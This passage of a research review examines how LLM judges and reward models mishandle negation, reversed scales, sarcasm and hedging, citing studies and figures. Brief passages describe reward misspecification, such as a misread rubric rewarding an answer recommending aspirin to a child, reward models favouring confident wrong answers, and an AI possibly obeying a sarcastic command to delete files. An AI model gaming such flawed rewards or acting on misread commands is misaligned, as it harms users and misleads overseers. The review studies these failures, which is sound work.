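| Negated praise should score as negative when neutral words separate the "not" from the praise | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

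The systems handled some short sentences correctly but almost always failed when the negation was some distance from the word it affected. RoBERTa, an early language model also tested, failed only 7.2% of the tests with the negation at the end, so distance was already much less of a problem for at least one language model.

### Why do models repeat an answer when the question is negated?

Newer models have a different problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six existing datasets and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any other city is a good answer. They gave the resulting 105,048 pairs of questions to eight models and looked at the cases where a model had answered the original correctly.

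When asked the negated question, the models repeated their original answer in 37% (Gemma 3 27B) to 71% (Llama 3.1 8B) of these cases. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated itself 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. This is surprising, because a person who is certain that Madrid is the capital also knows which answer to avoid.

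To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. Part of the explanation is in attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. When the model answers the original question, some heads use the word "Spain" to bring up "Madrid". Adding "not" weakens this effect. Other heads preserve the information that the answer should be a city, and neurons in the later layers then raise the probability of particular candidates, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was.

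In effect, the "not" lowers the model's support for the original answer and raises its support for a stock alternative. The model doesn't first choose "Madrid" and then rule it out, so if its support for "Madrid" is strong enough, it still answers "Madrid". The process can also fail when the stock alternative is the answer the model should avoid, as "Paris" would be in a question about France.

Measurements inside Gemma 3 12B fit this account. When the model changed its answer, the share of one head's attention that went to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% in the original questions to 8.6% in the negated versions. When the model repeated its answer, the share fell less, from 38.1% to 17.2%. In these failed cases, the negation had some effect, but not enough to change the answer. Doubling its effect on 256 selected neurons made the model stop giving its original answer in 41% of them.

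SO-CAL's shift can fall short in a similar way, since it leaves "not excellent" at +1, which still counts as mild praise. The comparison is loose because the language model's adjustment has no fixed size, but in both cases negation doesn't fully cancel a strong enough starting value.

### Are the negated questions too strange?

Hardly anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a person who received the question in a message might take the "not" for a typing error and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues screened their questions and removed 17% of them, but this does not answer the objection, because they told the model that did the checking to assess grammar and meaning and not to reject a question for being unusual.

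The finding about confidence doesn't rule out this explanation either. The more obvious the original answer is, the more likely it seems that the "not" was a slip. Asking people the same questions would show how many of the repeated answers are sensible guesses about what the questioner meant.

An older criticism of such tests, made in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024), is that a model may have understood a negation and still produce a fact it has seen thousands of times. The paper also notes that very few words correctly complete "A robin is a ...", while a huge number complete "A robin is not a ...", so looking only at a model's top choice is unfair.

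Their own test avoids both problems by putting the relevant information in the text. For example, after "Maria is a doctor who doesn't like to swim", a model should not complete "She is happy to ..." with "swim". Of the four early language models they tested, only the larger version of RoBERTa came reasonably close to the expected behaviour, and all four still chose the negated verb in a significant number of cases.

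Stored knowledge cannot explain all of the newer results. Two of Yoon and colleagues' six datasets are about invented people, whom no model could have read about in training. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answers on 33% of the negated questions in one and 65% in the other. But those questions are as odd as the one about Spain, so the objection about strangeness still applies.

It is also unclear how much the result matters for grading, because a judge usually checks whether a given answer is right instead of producing its own.

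### Can models compare affirmative and negated statements?

Deciding whether an answer agrees with a reference mostly means comparing statements, and models can be very good at that. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined.

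Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was nearly perfect on 4,000 prompts covering every combination of affirmative and negated sentences. It was still 98.9% accurate when the researchers added two irrelevant assumptions to each prompt. They also checked that it was relying on the relevant assumption. Adding or removing a "not" there shifted the model's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one.

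The correct answer is found by assigning +1 to an affirmative statement and −1 to a negated one, then multiplying the assumption's value by the claim's. The example above gives −1 × 1 = −1, so the claim is false. If both sentences are negated, the product is +1 and the claim is true. If the sentences describe different events, such as visits to different places, the result is 0 and the claim's truth cannot be determined.

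Taboada and colleagues found this same sign-flipping too crude for sentiment. It works for correctness because a claim that is not true is false, while something "not excellent" could be anything from good to atrocious. "Not" is therefore easier to interpret for a judge that only checks correctness than it was for a sentiment program.

The sentences in this test are very simple, with two proper names and one verb directly after "did not". They contain none of the scope problems that the older systems handled badly. Of seven open models of similar size, only three were more than 85% accurate on all the tests. The other four scored below 60% when the assumption and the claim described different events, which has more to do with failing to notice that the events differ than with misreading "not".

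By contrast, Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and slightly larger relative of Qwen3-8B, repeated its original answer on 47% of Yoon and colleagues' negated questions. The models differ, but the difference between the tasks probably explains most of the gap. Doan and colleagues asked a natural question about facts in the prompt, and there was no well-known answer that might have led the model to ignore the negation.

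### What happens when a judge of images gets a negated question?

The most direct evidence on graders comes from images. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) built *NEGT2IBENCH*, which tests whether image generators follow prompts such as "a photo of a non-wooden bench". To find a reliable way to score the images, they collected three human labels for each of 600 images and compared the majority label with the verdicts of eight automatic judges that take an image and a question.

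The judges answered a separate question about each requirement in the prompt. Questions about negated requirements came in two forms. If the prompt asked for a bench that isn't wooden and the picture is correct, the right answer to "Is the bench wooden?" is "no", and the right answer to "Is the bench non-wooden?" is "yes". Everything else stayed the same, so the two questions form a minimal pair.

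Elfatairy and colleagues report agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with the human majority 88.5% of the time on affirmative questions and 84.7% of the time on negated ones. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 74.3 to 66.5 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100. With affirmative questions, people accepted 34.3% of the images and the judge accepted 33.5%. Two unrelated graders with those acceptance rates would agree on 55.2% of the images by chance, both accepting 11.5% and both rejecting 43.7%. Kappa is then (0.885 − 0.552)/(1 − 0.552), or 0.743, which the researchers multiply by 100.

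Agreement fell for all eight judges, by 1.3 to 18.8 points. The last column of the table shows the share of negated requirements for which each judge's yes-or-no answer changed with the wording.

| Judge | Kappa, affirmative questions | Kappa, negated questions | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 66.5 | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.7 | 54.1 | 62.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.5 | 52.6 | 51.1% |
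| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.0 | 50.2 | 58.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.7 | 41.8 | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.8 | 44.3 | 40.7% |
| VQAScore | 49.9 | 48.6 | 80.0% |
| mPLUG | 16.0 | 10.1 | 46.3% |

A judge's answer should change every time a question is negated. If it says "yes" both to a question about the bench and to the negated version, one of its answers must be wrong, whatever the picture shows. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 judge contradicted itself more often than the 8-billion-parameter one, so a larger model is not necessarily more consistent.

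The loss of up to 18.8 points understates the problem, because fewer than one in five of the human-labelled statements were negated. On the negated statements, Qwen3-VL-8B caught 84% of violations when the question was affirmative and 36% when it was negated. A developer who used the negated question would let through most of the pictures that showed what the prompt had ruled out.

The human labellers saw only the affirmative questions, so the study did not measure how often people would wrongly answer "Is the bench non-wooden?" The labellers agreed with each other less about negated requirements than about affirmative ones, which suggests that the negated cases were harder. That difficulty cannot explain the judges' losses, since both wordings covered the same pictures. All eight judges are also fairly small by current standards, and the leading commercial models might do better.

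### Reward scores for images

Elfatairy and colleagues also tested six systems that score a picture and its prompt without answering questions. Three measure how similar the picture is to the text. The other three, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, are reward models trained on people's preferences.

The researchers compared each system's ranking of the pictures with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, scaled so that 100 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −100 means one is the reverse of the other. The six systems scored between 20.5 and 49.1 on prompts with a single affirmative statement, and between −22.2 and 20.7 on prompts with a single negated statement. PickScore, the best on affirmative prompts, fell from 49.1 to −1.9. Each group had only 90 pictures, so the individual figures are rough, but all six systems did worse on the negated prompts.

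They also did poorly when a prompt contained two negated statements and no affirmative ones. When it contained one of each, several did better, with PickScore rising to 41.7. A likely explanation for the failures is that these systems, like a lexicon without a negation rule, respond to the things a prompt mentions even when it negates them. The prompt "a non-red cup" still contains "red", so a picture of a red cup matches more of its words than a picture of a blue one.

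Text reward models also learn from preferences, so the same could happen to them, but the image systems are weak evidence of how often it would. Most of the six build on CLIP, an older type of model that matches pictures with captions. Elfatairy and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP-family models performed near chance on negated captions. Text reward models generally start from far more capable language models.

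### What about judges and reward models for text?

The obvious experiment is to add or remove a "not" in an answer and see whether the score moves in the right direction. None of the studies above did this with a text judge or a text reward model.

*This is not correct!* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) studied an earlier kind of text scorer: metrics that score a generated sentence by its similarity to a reference sentence. Metrics built on language models were insensitive to negation, so a sentence that contradicted the reference could still get a high score. Training one such metric on negated sentences made it more sensitive to negation. LLM judges work quite differently, so this failure does not show that they misread negation too.

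Yoon and colleagues' study contains some indirect evidence, because it tested GPT-5.6 Luna and also used it to judge whether a model's answers to the original and negated questions were the same. Luna's judgments matched the human majority in 98% of the cases the researchers checked. Yet when Luna was tested, it gave its original answer again for 52% of the negated questions. A model can therefore recognise an error that it often makes itself. But the judge only had to compare two answers, such as "Madrid" and "Madrid", and could do so without interpreting the "not" in the question.

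GPT-5.6 Luna did have to understand negation when it screened the questions. One criterion was whether the negation applied to the whole original statement, and on this criterion the judge agreed with the human majority for 85% of 240 questions. Many of its objections were to "never", which it read as adding a meaning about time. The people who checked its work also disagreed with one another about "never", so the judge's strictness was not obviously wrong.

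The judge and the human majority agreed on 91% of decisions across all three screening criteria, but kappa was only 0.33. Nearly every question passed, so two graders who passed almost everything without reading it would also have agreed most of the time. This makes the 91% agreement much weaker evidence that the judge understands negation than it appears.

A better test of a text reward model would use the same two answers with different questions. For "Is 91 prime?", the answer "It is not a prime number" should score higher than "It is a prime number". For "Is 97 prime?", the order should be reversed. A reward model that scores answers higher or lower just because they contain "not" would get one of the two questions wrong. Christian and colleagues found hints that one reward model has a similar bias, avoiding negative answers even when the question calls for one.

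The scope of a negation, meaning the words it applies to, needs a separate test. "Take the tablets with food, not on an empty stomach" and "Take the tablets on an empty stomach, not with food" contain the same words but give opposite advice. A scorer that detected the "not" but misjudged which words it applied to could give both sentences the same score.

### When a criterion describes a fault

Rubrics can introduce a reversal even when neither the answer nor the criterion contains the word "not". Each criterion in HealthBench, the set of medical conversations mentioned earlier, is worth between −10 and +10 points, and those with negative points describe faults. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how a program adds up the points of every criterion the answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points.

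*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that, for a criterion with negative points, "met" means the fault is present. In ordinary English, meeting a criterion is good. A judge that reads "met" in the ordinary sense will mark an answer without the fault as meeting the criterion, and the program will then deduct points for a fault that isn't there.

Suppose a parent asks how to care for a child with flu. The rubric gives 8 points for explaining when to seek urgent help, 4 points for advising fluids and −6 points for "Recommends aspirin", which can be dangerous for children with flu. Two answers earn the 12 positive points, but one also recommends aspirin.

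| Judge's reading of "met" for the aspirin criterion | Careful answer | Answer that recommends aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is present | 12/12 = 1.0 | 6/12 = 0.5 |
| The answer is fine on this point | 6/12 = 0.5 | 12/12 = 1.0 |

The misreading makes the dangerous answer score twice as high as the careful one. A policy trained with these scores as rewards would learn to recommend aspirin.

The instructions to the judge do little to discourage it from reading "true" as a good result. *MEDIC* (2024) reproduces part of HealthBench's grading prompt, in which the judge fills in a field called "criteria_met" with true or false, and nothing in that name suggests that "true" could be a bad result. The judge should answer true only if the response meets every part of the criterion, with an exception for lists of examples.

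*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) follows HealthBench's scoring convention and includes special rules for criteria with negative weights in its grading prompts. Any such rule has to make clear that "false" is the right verdict on these criteria for a good answer. Including the rules suggests that the researchers saw a risk of confusion, but it doesn't show how often judges get confused.

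Other rubrics use awkward terminology too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote *LEXRUBRIC*, a set of 12,337 criteria for grading answers to Chinese legal questions, which also uses points from −10 to 10. Their judge decides whether an answer "satisfies" each criterion, even when the criterion describes misleading advice. When they explain their scoring formula, they use "triggers" instead, which is a clearer word for a fault.

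A judge's overall accuracy can hide this kind of error. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as graders by comparing their verdicts with Claude Opus 4.6's, and many of the models agreed with it 78% to 87% of the time. If a fifth of a rubric's criteria described faults, a judge that got all of those backwards and everything else right would still be 80% accurate, which is within that range.

The same study found that cheap judges with imperfect agreement often trained policies almost as well as expensive ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the study did not examine which kinds of errors affect training. Random mistakes can partly cancel out over many answers, but a judge that consistently misread criteria about faults would keep rewarding those faults.

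Rewording the criterion as "Does not recommend aspirin", worth 6 points, would give "met" its usual meaning, but the judge would then have to interpret the "not". The image judges did better when the question was affirmative and the program did the reversal. If text judges behave the same way, the best wording would be a plain question, such as "Does the answer recommend aspirin?", with the program assigning the points. Criteria such as "Fails to mention urgent help", worth −5 points, are probably the worst choice, because the judge has to return "false" when the answer does mention urgent help.

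### Do judges follow a reversed scale?

Telling a judge that 1 means excellent creates a similar problem, since high numbers usually go with high quality. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on five sets of texts with a normal scale and a reversed one. Only the numbers attached to the descriptions of good and bad answers changed.

To compare the results, the researchers converted the reversed scores back to the normal scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, they subtracted each score from 6, so a reversed score of 1 became a 5. They also ran the normal scale twice as a control. They report the difference between how often a judge gave the same score on a repeat run and how often its converted score matched the original.

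The reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and text set, and in 30 the reduction was more than the two percentage points the researchers allowed for noise. Gemma-4-31B had the largest drop. On MT-Bench, where scores run from 1 to 10, it matched its own score 95.6% of the time on a repeat run but only 62.3% of the time after the reversal. GPT-5.4 did better, losing 4.2 points on a set of summaries and none on a set of answers with verifiable solutions, though it lost 15.5 points on MT-Bench. Greater size did not help Qwen3.5, whose 122-billion-parameter version lost more than its 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five sets.

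Kim and colleagues counted a match only when the two scores were identical, so a 7 that became an 8 counts as a disagreement as much as a 9 that became a 2. These figures therefore do not mean that the judges often took the best answers for the worst. On the scale used for MT-Bench, a judge that ignored the reversal and gave the same number both times would never produce a match, because no whole number equals 11 minus itself. Gemma-4-31B's 62.3% means that it followed the new scale in at least that share of cases. The rest could include some complete reversals, but also many changes of only a point or two.

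## Is sarcasm misread when it is graded?

A person who writes "Absolutely adore it when my bus is late" is complaining, but the strongest word in the sentence is "adore". Sentiment systems often scored such sentences as praise. Recent language models recognise sarcasm almost perfectly in one test but only moderately well in others. There seems to be no published test of whether LLM judges and reward models grade sarcastic text correctly.

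### Why did sarcasm defeat sentiment systems?

Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013), in *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*, argued that in many sarcastic tweets a positive phrase such as "love" or "can't wait" comes just before something most people dislike, such as "being ignored" or "waking up early". Readers already know that waking up early is unpleasant, so the writer doesn't have to say so. A lexicon-based score counts "love" at its full positive value, with little negative value to offset it.

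The researchers wrote a program to collect such situations. It started with the word "love" and 175,000 tweets, a fifth of which were tagged #sarcasm or #sarcastic. The program gathered phrases that came directly after "love" and kept those that appeared there mostly in tagged tweets. It then used these situations to find more positive phrases, and repeated both steps until it found nothing new. It ended up with 46 positive phrases and 239 negative situations.

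The researchers tried several rules for spotting sarcasm on 3,000 other tweets, 23% of which human readers had judged sarcastic. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tweets that were sarcastic, and recall is the share of all sarcastic tweets that the rule flagged. The first two rows give the range for three sentiment lexicons.

| The rule calls a tweet sarcastic if it contains | Precision | Recall |
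|---|---|---|
| A positive word | 30–34% | 75–78% |
| A positive word, then a negative word close by | 30–40% | 9–13% |
| A learned positive verb phrase, then a learned negative situation close by | 70% | 9% |

Most of the sarcastic tweets contained a positive word, but so did many sincere ones. Requiring a negative word as well hardly improved precision, because sarcastic complaints rarely include one. The learned list of bad situations worked much better but covered few cases. It also caused some errors, such as counting "I love working there" as sarcastic because "working" was on the list.

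Sometimes the text contains no contrast. When Riloff and colleagues removed the tags from 1,600 tweets that their writers had marked as sarcastic, human readers judged only 45% of them sarcastic. One tweet they didn't judge sarcastic just called a hockey game the most boring ever. Nothing in its wording shows that this is a joke, though somebody who had watched the game might recognize it.

Maynard and Greenwood (2014), in *Who cares about sarcastic tweets?*, measured how much sarcasm reduced the accuracy of a lexicon-based program similar to SO-CAL. They ran it on 134 tweets tagged #sarcasm. Of the 44 sentences it correctly recognised as opinions, it got the polarity right in 12 (27%). With added rules for sarcasm, it got 34 right (77%). The sample is small, and the test was easy because the program could identify sarcasm from the tag. Nearly all the opinions were also negative, so a program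 that always answered "negative" would have been right about 90% of the time.

Even when a tweet is tagged #sarcasm, reversing the polarity of everything in it doesn't work. One author was "not happy" about waking at 5:15 and added the tags #greatstart and #sarcasm. The sarcasm applies only to "great start", and a program that also reversed "not happy" would turn that complaint into praise. Negation causes the same problem of scope. Another wrote "It's not like I wanted to eat breakfast anyway", which is a complaint when sarcastic but isn't praise when sincere, so there is no positive sentiment to reverse.

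### How well do people detect sarcasm in writing?

In *Identifying Sarcasm in Twitter*, González-Ibáñez, Muresan and Wacholder (2011) asked three people to sort 180 tweets into sarcastic and not sarcastic, with the tweet writers' own tags removed. The researchers treated those tags as the correct answers, reasoning that writers know best what they meant. The judges were right 67% of the time on average, about as often as a simple classifier that used single words (68%). In a separate test on tweets with emoticons, two judges were right 73% of the time.

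The judges blamed the short messages and the lack of context. Even when all three agreed, as they did on 129 of the 180 tweets, about 17% of their verdicts were wrong.

Longer messages from friends can be hard to read too. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes three studies by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger in which people were poor at judging the emotional tone of e-mails from both friends and strangers. They sometimes mistook sarcastic jibes for praise.

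Any test of a language model judge needs a comparison with careful human graders, and sarcasm complicates that comparison. More time and clearer instructions should make graders more reliable on most questions, but a careful grader who lacks the context can still misread sarcasm.

### How well do language models detect sarcasm?

The scores depend heavily on the texts. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, Inoshita and Mizuno (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini on two sets of posts from online debates and one set of tweets. The model classified 73.1% of the texts correctly on average. BERT, a much older language model that they had trained for the task, averaged 71.8%. Three methods of prompting GPT-4.1-mini to reason about clues or contradictions lowered its average slightly.

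*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) reports much higher scores on a set of posts it calls "hard sarcasm". Recall was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 99.0% for GPT-5 Mini, but about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% for GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 2.5 Flash also classified the benchmark's other posts almost perfectly, so it didn't get perfect recall by calling every post sarcastic. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model, cost about a fifth as much to run as GPT-5 Mini, but a developer who picked it to save money would lose nearly all of this ability.

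A high score on one set of texts may not carry over to another. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) reports that a BERT classifier scored 0.80 out of 1 when its training and test posts came from the same forum collection. When one set came from that collection and the other from tweets labelled by their writers, it scored 0.30 or 0.48, depending on which set it had trained on. Large language models don't need this kind of training, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a single benchmark.

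Telling types of sarcasm apart is harder still. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to label lines of dialogue, shown in context, as one of seven types of sarcasm or as not sarcastic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 57.1%. With the same prompt, it correctly labelled only 10% of polite sarcasm examples (insincere compliments and excessive courtesy), compared with 57% for a human annotator. It may have confused some of the examples it got wrong with another type, most often deadpan, so it didn't necessarily take the compliments as sincere.

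The models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may well do better.

### How does sarcastic praise pass for sincere praise?

Inoshita and Mizuno also built a system that applies the idea of sarcasm as contrast directly. Several copies of a language model each do one part of the work. One rates the literal meaning of the text from −1 to 1. Another imagines a situation in which somebody might say it, and a third rates how people would normally feel about that situation, on the same scale. The system then subtracts:

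contrast = literal rating − normal feeling about the situation

For the late bus, the ratings might be +0.8 for "adore" and −0.6 for the delay, which gives a contrast of 1.4. Another copy rates how likely the writer is to have intended sarcasm, from 0 to 1, and a small statistical model combines the results. The complete system was 75.0% accurate, about two percentage points better than GPT-4.1-mini alone.

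The system misclassified this sarcastic text as sincere: "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." The literal rating was 0.80. The rating for how people normally feel about the situation was also 0.80, because the model rated praise as socially desirable, so the contrast between the two was zero. The rating for sarcastic intent was only 0.10.

The model could hardly have read the praise any other way with the information it had. The text mentions the late bus but not what the publication contained, so the model had to infer the situation from the praise alone, and it inferred one that deserved praise. A reader who knew that the publication was full of insults would recognize the sarcasm at once.

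An LLM judge often has more context than this system because it is given the user's question and sometimes a reference answer. That context may make the contrast visible, but the judge may not use it.

### Is detecting sarcasm the same as grading it?

A detection prompt mentions that the text may be sarcastic, but a grading prompt is usually about accuracy or helpfulness, so the judge has to notice the sarcasm on its own and account for it in the verdict. A model could therefore do well at detection and badly at grading. The reverse is also possible, because a judge might understand what a sarcastic answer means without being able to name the type of sarcasm.

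Some studies come close to testing whether graders misread sarcasm. In *GRASP* (2026), the judge, Qwen3.5-Plus, scores models' explanations of sarcastic posts on a scale of 1 to 5. But the explanations are sincere, so the judge is grading text about sarcasm rather than sarcastic text.

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compares how 211 students and several models rated sentences on 40 questions, such as how positive or how sarcastic each sentence was. The sentences were nearly minimal pairs, such as "I love your shirt, for now" and "I love your shirt". GPT-4's ratings were the closest to the students'. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B, the pattern of similarities among the sarcastic sentences was essentially unrelated to the human pattern, with a correlation of 0.007 in one condition.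 But these comparisons combine all 40 questions, so they don't show whether adding "for now" made a model rate the compliment as less positive. The models also rated standalone sentences, not answers to a question or prompt.

A grader could encounter sarcasm in the answer, the user's request, or a user's reaction that developers later treat as a preference label.

### Sarcasm in the answer

Suppose a user asks whether to spend all their savings on lottery tickets, and a chatbot replies, "Fantastic plan, what could possibly go wrong?" A judge that takes this literally will return "no" for the rubric criterion "Advises against the plan", even though the reply is a warning. A reward model might instead overrate the reply because it sounds encouraging.

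Christian and colleagues found that reward models preferred positive words, which gives some reason to expect such models to overrate sarcastic praise. But the preference depended on the question, and the researchers didn't test sarcasm.

The angry answers in CALM are not a test of this either. They can have a sarcastic edge, but the solutions themselves are literal.

Sarcastic answers are probably rare unless users ask for them. Arena's finding on very negative answers suggests that some users do, and a judge that missed the sarcasm would mark down answers for doing what those users wanted.

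### Sarcasm in the request

A user who has just received a very long answer might write sarcastically, "Wonderful, please make it even longer." If the judge takes this literally, it will score a longer answer above the short one the user wants. If a rubric is written from the literal request, a judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward the wrong answer.

Comparing the judge with another language model might not reveal the mistake, because both could misread the request in the same way. The policy could misread it too, and would then write the long answer and receive a high score.

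Gao, Jeong and colleagues warn that an AI system might carry out a sarcastic command, which could do harm if the system can delete files or send messages. They didn't test this, and only asked models to classify or write sarcastic lines. There seems to be no study of how judges grade answers to sarcastic requests.

### Sarcasm in user feedback

Some training methods use a person's reply to a chatbot as a label for the chatbot's previous answer. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a model classifies each user reply in its past conversations as positive or negative feedback, with a neutral option in one version. The prompt includes a small sentiment lexicon, listing words such as "no", "not" and "undo" as common in negative feedback and "good", "yes" and "correct" as common in positive feedback. The model can also use other cues.

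A user who writes "Good, you've deleted the wrong file" is using a positive word sarcastically. If a judge or reward model scores the message as praise, training on that score will make the assistant more likely to delete the wrong file again.

Researchers still use language models to read feedback in this way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in two large collections of chatbot conversations, and its subtitle describes such feedback as "noisy as a learning signal". *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also used a model to extract feedback from whole conversations and sort it into categories. Sarcasm could cause some of this noise, but there seems to be no estimate of how much.

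Even a small amount of sarcasm could matter, because people are more likely to be sarcastic about bad answers than good ones. Suppose sarcastic replies make up only 1% of all feedback but 60% of the reactions to one particular failure. A model that scored the sarcastic replies as praise would record 60% approval for that failure, even if every user was annoyed.

A conversation gives the model a better chance of recognizing sarcasm than a lone tweet would, because the model can compare the word "good" with the wrong file. But users may not make the contrast as clear as they think. *Egocentrism over e-mail*, a 2005 paper reporting five experiments, found that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail, where the reader can't hear their tone of voice.

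### What experiment would settle the question?

The experiment has to show whether a judge misreads sarcasm or penalizes its tone. A minimal pair can't do this, because either could lower the sarcastic answer's score. Adding a third answer that is rude but literal solves the problem. All three could respond to a user who asks, "I deleted my only backup before updating my computer. Was that wise?"

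| Answer | Meaning | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| "No, that was a mistake." | Correct | Plain |
| "No, that was a mistake, as anyone could have told you." | Correct | Rude but literal |
| "Oh yes, deleting your only backup was a stroke of genius." | Correct | Sarcastic |
| "Yes, deleting your only backup was sensible." | Wrong | Plain |

A judge told to grade only correctness should pass the first three answers and fail the last. If it fails the sarcastic answer but passes the rude one, it has probably misread the sarcasm. If it fails both, it is reacting to the tone. A reward model has no such instructions, so the rude answer gives a rough idea of how much an unpleasant tone lowers the score. If the sarcastic answer scores far below the rude one and close to the wrong one, that suggests a misreading.

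A judge that passed every sarcastic answer would also do well on these four answers, so some items need a sarcastic answer that is wrong, such as "Sure, if you enjoy wasting an afternoon" in reply to someone who asks whether to make a backup.

Requests and feedback allow a cleaner test because the same words can be sincere in one context and sarcastic in another. "Great job, exactly what I needed" should count as positive feedback after a chatbot has fixed a file and as negative after it has deleted one. After "Please make it even longer", a long answer should score higher if the user has been asking for more detail, and a short one should score higher if the user has been complaining about length.

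The researchers should also ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether the text is sarcastic. If a model labels the text sarcastic but still grades it literally, it can detect the sarcasm but fails to account for it when grading. As in other tests of judges, repeat runs with nothing changed would serve as the control.

Human graders should see the same context as the models and say what each text means before grading it. Items they disagree on should go in a separate group, because it would be unfair to mark a model down for missing sarcasm that people also miss. About 200 clear items would be enough for a first estimate. If a judge misread 5% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

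## Are cautious answers marked down?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between a correct answer that was hedged (expressed uncertainty) and a wrong answer that wasn't. If a user asked for the first prime number above 50, for example, the choice might be between "I'm not sure, but I think it's 53" and "It's 51", which is wrong because 51 is 3 times 17. On grade-school mathematics, all five models chose the wrong answer more than half the time. Some LLM judges from 2024 also penalised hedges heavily, but nobody seems to have repeated that test on current judges.

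### How did older systems treat hedges?

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedging" in 1972, according to Farkas, Vincze and colleagues in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (2010). Linguists have studied hedges intensively since then, and *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017) cites a 1998 study by Ken Hyland as an example.

Farkas and colleagues ran a contest in which 23 teams wrote programs to find hedges. The aim was to help software that collects facts from text, such as which proteins interact, separate speculation from established results. Part of the contest used biology articles, where the hedges included "may", "suggest" and "likely". The programs also had to mark which part of the sentence each hedge applied to. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", for example, the thickening is stated as fact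 and only the cystitis is uncertain.

The rest of the contest used Wikipedia paragraphs with "weasel words", such as "Some people claim", which make a statement sound supported without naming a source. "Clearly" and "obviously" also count as weasel words, although they sound certain.

The contest scored programs from 0 to 100 on combined precision and recall. The best scores were 86.4 for finding hedged sentences in biology, 60.2 for finding them in Wikipedia and 57.3 for marking the exact scope of each hedge. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, later set a new top score on the Wikipedia data with a neural network that also used each word's part of speech.

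A biologist who writes "may" is reporting how strong the evidence is, so deleting the word would make the sentence less accurate. Wikipedia's editors, however, want weasel words removed. A judge that treated every hedge as a weasel word would penalise careful answers along with evasive ones.

Sentiment systems had the narrower problem of deciding how much praise to count in "might be good". SO-CAL counts none, because it ignores praise that comes with a modal verb, such as "might" here or "should" in "This should have been a great movie". Taboada and colleagues applied the same rule to clauses with "if" or with verbs such as "expect" and "doubt". The rule raised accuracy on four collections of reviews from 71.4% to 72.7%.

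People still hear some praise in positive words softened by a modal such as "might". In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2016), Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed people four words or phrases at a time, asked which was the most positive and which the most negative, and turned the choices into ratings from −1 to 1. Adding a modal lowered the ratings of positive words by 0.317 on average, about a third as much as adding a negation did (0.926). But a modal can also reverse an opinion, as in "In theory, the phone should have worked even under water", an example from Wiegand, Balahur and Roth's *A Survey on the Role of Negation* (2010).

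For a judge that grades only correctness, a hedge should cost nothing, because "I think it's 53" and "It's 53" give the same number.

### What happens when a correct answer is hedged?

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests this. It starts from 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of each answer, one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure" and one with a strengthener such as "I am confident that". The phrases came from the 20 hedges and 20 strengtheners that language models use most often. People then labelled the answers as correct or wrong and edited any phrase that sounded unnatural.

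Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether that version was correct. These results are for the answers GPT-4 wrote, of which 844 were correct and 156 were wrong.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | With strengthener | With hedge | Wrong answers rejected: plain | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
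| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
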